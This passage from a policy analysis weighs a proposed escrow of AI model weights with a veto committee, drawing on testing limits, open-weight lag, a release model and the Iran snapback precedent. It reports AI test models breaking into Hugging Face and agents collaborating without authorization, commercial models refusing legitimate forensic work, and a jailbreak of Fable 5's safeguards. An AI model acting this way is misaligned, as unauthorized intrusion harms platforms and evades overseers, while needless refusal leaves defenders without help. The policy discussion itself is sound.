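The White House has not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. States that had accepted a promise of weights would need to know that before signing anything.

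By early December there was little sign of a change in policy on open weights. On 24 November a White House official described the administration's policy toward them as "strong support" (The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). The administration has concentrated on a voluntary accord in which six large companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These auditors might notice a danger, but they can't cancel a release.

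### What people found late

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a model Anthropic had already released, and got it to perform hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes' notice. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

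The Commerce Department already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, but another company's researchers found the flaw. The department and Anthropic disagreed about what the flaw meant. Anthropic said that other available models could do the same things and that defenders did them routinely, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat. The nineteen days of negotiation would have fitted into a 45-day window, but veto members following the dispute from outside would still not have known who was right.

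An investigation by the developer itself can take longer. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mitchell reports that they carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests that month, but its full investigation came out on 26 August, 44 days after the last of those actions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarizes the investigation, which named an internal research model as the main driver and described agents that collaborated without authorization. OpenAI had the best access to the evidence and a strong reason to hurry, but still needed almost all of a 45-day window.

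Some abilities show up much faster. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to its Mythos model in the spring of 2026. In the first month the model flagged more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws in their software, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 in one version of the Firefox browser (R&D World (2026)). Testers can confirm a software flaw by running the attack on a copy of the program. For biological weapons, they have to measure how well volunteers do on harmless substitutes or separate steps, with and without the model, because they can't let anyone finish a weapon.

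The difference between the two results is called uplift. The US government's method for measuring it was still a draft in late November, when NIST asked for public comments in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). There is also no standard test for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier methods check only the outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. Reading every step takes far longer than checking the outcome.

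A few weeks are therefore enough to find some dangers, mostly in hacking, but not enough to rule out the rest. If the veto members commission the slow tests early in the year of commercial use, before the window opens, the results can arrive in time for the decision. The XRP Ledger's operators had similarly planned their final verification as a last check before lending began.

### Why weights need harder tests

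The company that runs a hosted model can repair it after a mistake. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, Fable 5 came back after Anthropic explained its filters, called classifiers, to officials. Leicht points out that such an explanation can't reassure anyone about open weights, because users can train these guardrails out of the model.

This kind of retraining, called fine-tuning, continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. *Beyond the Binary* describes it as cheap and easy, and adds that people can weaken a model's safeguards this way by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products may end up with one that refuses fewer requests, and standard tests often miss the change.

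Testers can fine-tune the model themselves, as a determined misuser would. Commey notes that OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models under hostile fine-tuning before publishing them in 2025. Such a test gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, because somebody may find a better training method a year later and apply it to the same weights.

Officials who review a hosted model can treat a gap in its safeguards as a bug that the company will fix, but the gap is permanent once the weights are published. So a fair test for a release is whether the model would be tolerable with no safeguards at all, which is much stricter than any test Fable 5 had to pass.

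Safeguards in published weights still have some use because many casual misusers won't bother to remove them. Commey assumes for illustration that safeguards deter 62 percent of casual misuse, but nobody has measured the real figure.

### What a year of use can reveal

A model that comes out of escrow is better understood than a new one. Customers have used it for a year, attackers have tried to get around its safeguards, and outside researchers have published its weaknesses. R&D World cites a count in which the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in early 2026. At the 2026 rate, the builder would have released about seven newer models by the time the window opened, and testers could use those to probe the old one.

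However, customers used the model behind filters that year, so the record covers the filtered service and is only weak evidence about the weights alone. If the filters blocked every question about pathogens, a year without incidents gives the veto members no evidence of how well the model would have answered.

The builder also holds most of the record of how the model has been used, including which requests its filters blocked and how often people got past them. It may prefer to keep the model to itself, and if it hands over only a selection of the logs in the last week, it can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. An agreement would therefore have to give the veto members access to the logs from the first day.

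### How far behind are open-weight models?

If an equally capable model is already free to download, releasing another adds little danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its estimate of that gap for January to September 2025 was six to ten months.

In the escrow example, the weights come out about 13 and a half months after the model goes on sale. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would have caught up six and a half to nine and a half months before the release. The veto members could then ask whether the escrowed model does anything that the best open model can't, which is a fairly easy question to answer.

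This reassurance depends on several assumptions. AISI measured only hacking ability, and the lag may be longer for biology. Commey, who reports the figures, notes that the 2025 range comes from internal tests with no public breakdown by model, and that the evidence on long attacks covers only a handful of simulated networks. An older estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited in *Beyond the Binary*, put the 2024 lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. With a 22-month lag, the escrowed model would come out eight and a half months before any free equivalent.

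Few people can run the largest free models. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run it. Many more people could run a smaller escrowed model with the same abilities.

The agreement could also undermine the comparison. If the states that agree not to build frontier models include those whose companies now publish the best open weights, those companies may stop publishing free equivalents. The lag would then grow, and each release from escrow would add more danger than today's figures indicate. The argument from rival models therefore weakens as more states join.

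### Who is delayed when a model stays closed

Commey turns the argument about substitutes into a mathematical model. In the model, a laboratory has an AI system that helps both attackers and defenders. If the laboratory keeps the system closed, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, for instance by stealing the weights or waiting for a rival's release. Each group's search takes a random time, with a constant chance of success at any moment. In the baseline, attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

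The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which the group obtains one. After one year this is about 39 percent for the skilled attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it then gives more new ability to the defenders. But a third group, the opportunists, has almost no substitutes, so a release would give them nearly all of the model's ability.

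Commey compares four policies by adding up benefits and harms over time, with a one-off penalty for releases that nobody can take back. Higher scores are better, and the last column gives the share of 2,048 sets of assumptions in which each policy scored highest.

| Policy | Baseline score | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted or gated access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
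| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Delayed release narrowly comes out best at the baseline, with a delay of 1.72 years. The length means little because it is close to the two-year limit Commey imposed. Hosted access came out best in 18.3 percent of cases, and in 32.3 percent when the ranges for the assumptions were widened. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges, but they do show which assumptions matter. For example, hosted access came out best in 2.5 percent of cases where opportunistic misuse was mild and in 38.2 percent where it was severe.

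The same model gives the chance that the selected defenders get their protection working before either the attackers find a substitute or the public release arrives. This chance is μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ+λ)*T*)), where μ is the defenders' speed of deployment, λ the attackers' rate and *T* the length of the head start. With the baseline values of 2.5 and 0.95, defenders succeed in about 25 percent of cases with a head start of 45 days and about 70 percent with a head start of a year. To benefit, defenders need the AI model when it goes on sale, because a window at the end of the year is much too short.

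Hosted access doesn't always serve defenders well either. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July break-in, commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the request as an attack. The company finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. Cancelling a release can therefore leave defenders without a tool they need.

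None of the four policies includes a cancellation. Commey assumes that the laboratory commits itself at the start and nobody learns anything new afterward, so the results don't measure the value of a veto. Commey also assumes that the two groups' searches are independent, although a rival's open release would end both on the same day. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers need to find a substitute. Commey's model is more useful as a list of what the veto members should find out than as an argument for or against release.

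### What would count as proof?

An agreement could let the veto members cancel a release if the model passes a preset threshold, if someone documents an incident, or if experts judge the model too dangerous, but each of these standards fails in a different way.

A threshold is the easiest to check afterward. The parties would fix the tests and the failing scores before the year begins, and the members would sign a cancellation only if the model reached those scores. A classified test like the one in the US order wouldn't work, because the states waiting for the weights couldn't check the result. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI suggests setting shared thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but concedes that applying such standards would need some judgment. Perplexity tracks general ability, so two models with the same score may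 know very different amounts about pathogens.

A preset test misses dangers that nobody foresaw. It can also become outdated if, a year after the parties sign, every freely available model reaches the score that once seemed alarming. And a developer that regrets promising to release the weights could train the model to fail the test, then use the result to justify cancelling the release.

Even with a good test, deciding whether to cancel a release is hard. Suppose that ten of every 100 escrowed models are dangerous, and that the test flags eight of those and nine of the 90 harmless ones. Fewer than half of the 17 flagged models would be dangerous, as would two of the 83 that pass. If releasing a dangerous model does more than about 41 times as much harm as wrongly cancelling a harmless one, members who weigh the two harms would cancel every release, including those of models that passed.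 If the ratio were 1,000 to 1, the test would have to catch more than 99 percent of dangerous models before a pass could justify a release.

This is a strong reason to test for added danger. Testers could fine-tune the escrowed model and the best free model in the same way and compare them. If the escrowed model does no better, releasing it can do only limited harm, and the ratio falls to a level a realistic test can handle. The comparison would miss any difference in how easy the models are to run, so testers should report that too.

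A documented incident is harder to dispute because it has already happened. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, and a veto committee could use those reports. But by the time an incident is reported, the harm has been done, and the worst kinds of misuse may give no earlier warning. An incident's cause can also be unclear. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards in a test, so the attack is better evidence about the weights than about the filtered service.

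The committee's definition of danger also matters. Federal guidance from October 2026 covers agents that act without instruction and bypass their operators' controls (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). A committee that used that definition would have no grounds to act if the model helped a terrorist who asked it to.

Experts can weigh partial evidence and respond to dangers that no test or definition anticipated. But they can all make the same mistake, and their judgment can be influenced by whoever they answer to. In the Fable 5 episode, informed people disagreed widely about a single demonstration. War on the Rocks warned about the episode that without a proper institution, companies' unvalidated claims decide the outcome. An institution doesn't remove the problem if the government pressures it. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press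 that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally.

The Atlantic Council proposes a stricter procedure for suspending a model that is already in public use. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified a renewal. A written finding would also suit the veto committee, with the secret parts going only to testers whom the member states have cleared. The automatic lapse would not suit it, because weights released when a cancellation expires cannot be recalled, whereas the government can suspend a hosted model again if the danger returns.

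The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reverses the burden of proof, so nobody would have to prove a model dangerous to keep it closed. Companies would get an exemption from antitrust law and in return publish open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed independent risk tests. This is the closest published proposal to the escrow in its timing, but it would keep untested models and those with inconclusive results closed, whereas the escrow would release both.

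The standards could also be combined, with different numbers of signatures required. Three of the seven veto members could cancel if the model had failed the preset comparison or if an incident had been traced to its abilities, while five would be needed to cancel on their judgment alone. The higher threshold would make it hard for a few members to invent a danger, but, as in the earlier seven-member example, it would also let more real dangers through, in this case unforeseen ones.

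## Does a power to cancel undermine the promise of access?

Automatic release is valuable to the states waiting for the weights because nobody can later decide against it. If a committee can cancel the release, those states again seem to depend on someone else's decision.

### The objection

A supplier, meaning the builder and the government that regulates it, can cite a real danger to keep a model to itself. Every frontier model can help with something harmful, and experts who see the same evidence often disagree about how much it matters. The supplier knows the model best, so it can always make a case for cancelling. It is most tempted to cancel when the model is most valuable, which is also when other states need it most. When Venus's developers cancelled a proposal that would have moved power to a rival group, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were protecting the protocol or their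 own interests. Outsiders would have much the same difficulty judging a cancelled model release.

The recipients also have to keep their side of the agreement first. They stop their own research when they sign, but the weights are not due until years later, so a cancellation could leave them with neither the model nor the means to build one.

Even an honest committee could undermine the promise of access if its members were so afraid of releasing a dangerous model that they also cancelled the release of models that had passed their tests.

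Patell and Guest give two reasons why states find promises about future AI hard to believe. They discuss an American promise not to threaten other countries, but both reasons also apply to a promise of access. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's present conduct is weak evidence of what it will do once AI has made it much stronger, and a penalty that looks large today may look trivial by then. The second, the type shift problem, is that the state's intentions can change because new people take office or the same people change their minds.

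Reputation may not hold the supplier to its word either. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign rivals, and a dominant state would need other states' goodwill less. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that reputation would be the main reason to comply with such an agreement if states can't switch off each other's data centers. Finke adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain.

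### How much doubt can a recipient accept?

A recipient doesn't need certainty, only a promise that is better than its alternatives. A simple model, which is this reference's own, shows how much doubt that leaves room for. Let *V* be the value of access to the recipient, *O* the value of its next best option, and *c* the chance of cancellation that it expects. It accepts the bargain if

(1 − *c*) × *V* ≥ *O*

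The highest acceptable chance of cancellation is therefore 1 − *O*/*V*. If access is worth 100 and the next best option 80, the limit is 20 percent.

According to Abecassis and colleagues, a state's next best option might be to buy access to closed models, adopt open ones, pay for a national developer, or join other states in building a model. They rate the joint project best on both capability and independence, though they wrote the memo to argue for it. A state that could join such a project has a high *O* and can accept little risk of cancellation. A state that couldn't might have an *O* of 30, and would sign even if it expected the committee to cancel 70 percent of releases. So the states whose promise not to build matters most are the hardest to satisfy.

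Honest cancellations use up most of the 20 percent. In the previous section's example, the test flagged 17 of every 100 models, eight of them dangerous and nine harmless. If the committee cancels all 17, the recipient can accept only about a 3.6 percent chance, for each of the other 83, that the supplier will get it cancelled without good reason.

The expected harm that the veto prevents is the chance that a model is dangerous, times the chance that the committee catches it in time, times the harm it would do. If ten models in 100 are dangerous and the committee catches eight of them, this is 8 percent of the harm that one dangerous release would do. The veto also reduces the value of access by 17 percent. It is therefore worth having if a dangerous release would do more than about 2.1 times as much harm as access is worth to all the recipients together. A model that could help start a pandemic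 would surely do more harm than that.

But each state decides for itself whether to sign, and it may bear only a small part of the harm. The table shows the bargain's value to one recipient, on the same scale, depending on how much it would lose if a dangerous model were released. In both veto columns, the committee catches eight of the ten dangerous models. The recipient signs if that value is at least 80.

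| Recipient's own loss from a dangerous release | No veto | Veto, nine false alarms per 100 models | Veto, two false alarms per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 83 | 90 |
| 100 | 90 | 81 | 88 |
| 200 | 80 | 79 | 86 |
| 400 | 60 | 75 | 82 |

A recipient state that would lose 400 refuses a release that nobody can stop but accepts one with an accurate veto, so for that state the power to cancel makes the bargain possible. With nine false alarms, the veto never turns a refusal into an acceptance, and at a loss of 200 it turns an acceptance into a refusal. Unjustified cancellations have the same effect whether they come from bad tests or bad faith, so the strength of the objection depends on how many of them recipients should expect.

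### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

Diplomats dealt with a related problem in 2015. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program and the United Nations agreed to lift sanctions. If Iran broke the agreement, the Security Council would have to restore the sanctions. A Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, so Russia or China could have protected Iran.

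The solution, known as the snapback, was to make the return of sanctions the default. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the rules. Any participant may notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that continues the relief. If no member drafts one within ten days, the Council's president has to. If the Council doesn't adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day, so a veto can only block continued relief. The state that gave notice can stop the process within the 30 days by reporting that the parties have settled the issue.

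France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. According to Davenport (2025), in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, they had offered to extend the arrangement past its end date of 18 October if Iran became more open about its nuclear program, but the talks failed. The approaching date probably hurried them, since they could not have triggered the return of sanctions after it.

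On 19 September, the resolution to continue the relief failed, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, a six-month extension that Russia and China had proposed in August failed by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). The 30 days ended on the evening of 27 September in New York, and under the terms of the original resolution, the sanctions returned.

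The parties used the window to negotiate. Russia said Iran had made serious progress, including an agreement with nuclear inspectors on 9 September. France said Iran had refused a minimal demand for concrete steps, such as being open about the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The European states didn't have to win that argument, because sanctions were the default.

### What the veto could still reach

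Russia and China have never accepted the result. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", Russia's delegate told the Council. In a statement sent to the Council, Russia's foreign ministry argued that the Europeans had broken the resolution themselves and had skipped a dispute procedure that the agreement required (Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*). The United Kingdom replied that the process required only a notification. The resolution's wording favors the British view, because it only "encourages" participants to use the agreement's procedures first.

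The dispute has stopped much of the enforcement. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to prevent the Council from discussing the sanctions, and lost the vote 11 to 2 (United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*). But the committee that supervises the sanctions still had no chair in September. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the two countries also rejected eight candidates for the panel that monitors violations, and on 17 September vetoed the panel's renewal although 11 members supported it. The sanctions may still legally bind every member state, as the United Kingdom insists, but that doesn't help anyone find violations.

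A release of weights would be less vulnerable to this kind of obstruction. Sanctions work only while many governments keep enforcing them, whereas six holders have to publish their shares only once. A calendar date also leaves less to argue about than "significant non-performance". A cancellation, however, would invite the same arguments that Russia made. The recipients could say that the committee had skipped a step or that the wrong people had signed, and some of the holders might agree.

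Patell and Guest cite the snapback as a partial precedent for commitments that punish a violation automatically. They are unsure whether such a mechanism should include a way to stop it. A powerful state might use an emergency stop to escape punishment, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous. The escrow design has the same dilemma.

The resolution also contains a closer parallel to release by default. Countries that wanted to sell Iran certain nuclear-related goods submitted a proposal, which a commission of the agreement's participants reviewed for up to 20 working days, or 30 with an extension. After this review, a recommendation from the commission counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it within five working days (UN Security Council, 2016). Any permanent member could veto the rejection, so no single state could block a sale during this final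 window.

### Seats for the recipients

The escrow could copy this by requiring the recipients' consent to a cancellation. In the earlier design, any three of the seven veto members can cancel, so recipients with four seats could not stop a cancellation if the supplier controlled the other three. With a threshold of four, the supplier would need at least one recipient to agree.

Recipients want the model, though, and may discount evidence against it. If the supplier's three members each sign in 80 percent of the cases where a model is dangerous, but the four recipients each sign in only 40 percent, a threshold of four signatures stops about 66 percent of dangerous models. It would stop about 97 percent if each of the seven members signed in 80 percent of cases.

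The supplier could also get the missing signature by offering one recipient state private access to the model in return for helping to cancel the release for everyone else. Requiring two recipients to sign would make this harder, but dangerous models would be released more often.

### Suspensions that lapse

The committee could be allowed to suspend a release but not cancel it. The release would go ahead unless the members renewed the suspension every 90 days, for example. This would protect recipients if the committee stopped meeting or lost interest, but a supplier that controlled enough signatures could keep renewing the suspension indefinitely.

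If the AI model is dangerous, the members also have to cancel its release every time. In the earlier model of a seven-member guardian, a threshold of three succeeds in about 99.5 percent of cases. Over 20 renewals, or roughly five years, the chance that at least one cancellation fails and the weights are released is still about 9 percent.

Finke points out that companies and other interested groups can concentrate their lobbying around a fixed expiry date. Twenty renewal dates would give them 20 such opportunities.

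Waiting also hurts the recipients, because newer models make the escrowed one less useful. If access is worth 100 at first and loses five percent of its value each month, its value falls below 80 in the fifth month. A recipient that expected every release to wait that long would not sign, even if it were sure to get the weights eventually.

### Evidence before an arbiter

The rules could require the committee to submit written evidence to an arbiter, who would overturn unjustified cancellations. Suppose the arbiter overturns six of the nine false alarms in the example and, by mistake, one in ten of the justified cancellations. Cancellations then fall from 17 to about ten per 100 models, half the number the recipient can accept, while the number of dangerous models released rises from two to almost three.

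Somebody has to choose the arbiter, and the parties may want different things from one. Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when an agreement to limit AI can end. Governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently than the council does, or be more or less cautious overall. They would also see its rulings as a limit on their sovereignty. A recipient could reject an arbiter's ruling for the same reasons.

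Interested parties can also manufacture the evidence. Finke warns that companies would work to satisfy any condition for lifting the limits whether or not AI had become safer, while opponents might stage incidents to keep the limits in place. A supplier that wanted to cancel could likewise stage an incident that appears to involve the escrowed model. Whatever standard of evidence the agreement sets, the arbiter would have to investigate where the incident came from while the weights stayed locked.

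The snapback had no arbiter, whether by design or by luck, so a participant only had to state what it believed. An arbiter makes misuse harder, but it also adds a procedure that the losing side can claim was violated.

### A bond

The supplier could deposit something valuable with a third party as a bond, and forfeit the bond if it misuses the veto. In Patell and Guest's formal model of such commitments, the promise holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. An arbiter won't recognize every unjustified cancellation, and if it recognizes half of them, the bond has to be at least twice the gain.

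Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can set the right amount. A bond large enough to matter would be politically hard to approve at home, and if AI makes the supplier much richer, the same sum will matter less each year. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. They also ask when the supplier should get the deposit back, because after that it can break its promise without losing it. This is easier to answer for a release of weights, since the bond can stay in place until the weights are out. For a series of releases, it would have to stay until the last one.

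Patell and Guest's most practical idea is to keep AI chips in a country the supplier doesn't control. The supplier could go on using the chips over the internet, and the host country could seize them if the supplier broke its promise. Recipients that have given up their own programs would have more use for seized chips than for money, because they need computing power to run any model. But Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such arrangements today.

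If the supplier lost the bond after every cancellation, justified or not, it would have a reason to let a dangerous model be released. The penalty should therefore depend on whether the arbiter finds the cancellation justified, so a bond can't replace an arbiter.

### Substitute access

Recipients could get a substitute while the weights stay locked, such as filtered use of the model over the internet. If the substitute is worth *S*, a recipient accepts when (1 − *c*) × *V* + *c* × *S* ≥ *O*, so the highest acceptable chance of cancellation becomes (*V* − *O*)/(*V* − *S*). With *V* at 100, *O* at 80 and *S* at 60, that limit is 50 percent, compared with 20 percent without a substitute.

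The substitute has to be reliable. If the supplier runs the service, it can cut the recipients off, which is what they feared. If they think there is only an even chance that the service will last, *S* is worth 30 and the limit falls to about 29 percent. A facility outside the supplier's control could run the model instead, but the supplier would have to give it the weights, and the facility could leak them.

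An older model's weights are safer for the recipients, because the supplier can hand them over when the agreement starts and can't take them back. If those weights are worth 40, the recipients can accept a 33 percent chance of cancellation. Testers would have years of evidence about such a model, and free equivalents would probably exist by then, which would also reduce what the older weights are worth as a substitute.

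Unlike the other remedies, this one doesn't require anyone to judge whether a cancellation was justified. It also leaves the committee free to stop the release of a model it has doubts about.

### A cap on cancellations

If the agreement promises a series of models, it could limit the committee to two cancellations in every ten releases, so the recipients would lose at most 20 percent of the models. They could still lose more than 20 percent of the value, because a supplier would save its two cancellations for the best models.

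The cap also binds an honest committee. If the test flags 17 percent of models and the results are independent, it will flag three or more models in about 23 percent of groups of ten. In those cases, the committee would have to release at least one flagged model.

The results probably wouldn't be independent, because once models are good enough to help design a dangerous pathogen, most later models will be too. Cancelling the first two releases would use up the cap, and the rest, probably of even more capable models, would go ahead. So a cap would fail worst when the danger is greatest. The agreement could allow further cancellations if a majority of the recipients consent, which they would have good reason to do if the danger were clear and growing. If the agreement covers only one model, a cap does nothing, because a single cancellation already removes all the promised access.

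### Leaving the bargain

A cancellation could also free the recipients from their promise not to build. Resolution 2231 similarly records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. The supplier would then have to weigh the advantage of withholding its model against the return of its competitors.

Finke examined the exit rules of arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specifies the conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most let a state withdraw after a notice period, often only if it cites "extraordinary events". For an agreement to limit AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center.

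Four months would be much too short for states that had stopped their research years earlier. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, though they warn that such estimates are unreliable. A recipient's next best option therefore gets worse after it signs. If *O* falls from 80 to 30, the supplier can cancel up to 70 percent of releases before the recipient would do better to leave. Recipients could limit this by keeping a small research program, but that would weaken the promise they make in return for access.

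The agreement also shouldn't free the recipients after a justified cancellation. If the model really is dangerous, freeing them would encourage a dozen states to build something similar. The right to leave should probably apply only if the arbiter finds a cancellation unjustified or a suspension lasts longer than a set time.

A notice period would also give the supplier time to reconsider. Finke recounts that North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed the decision before its notice ran out. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many other parties still don't recognize that withdrawal.
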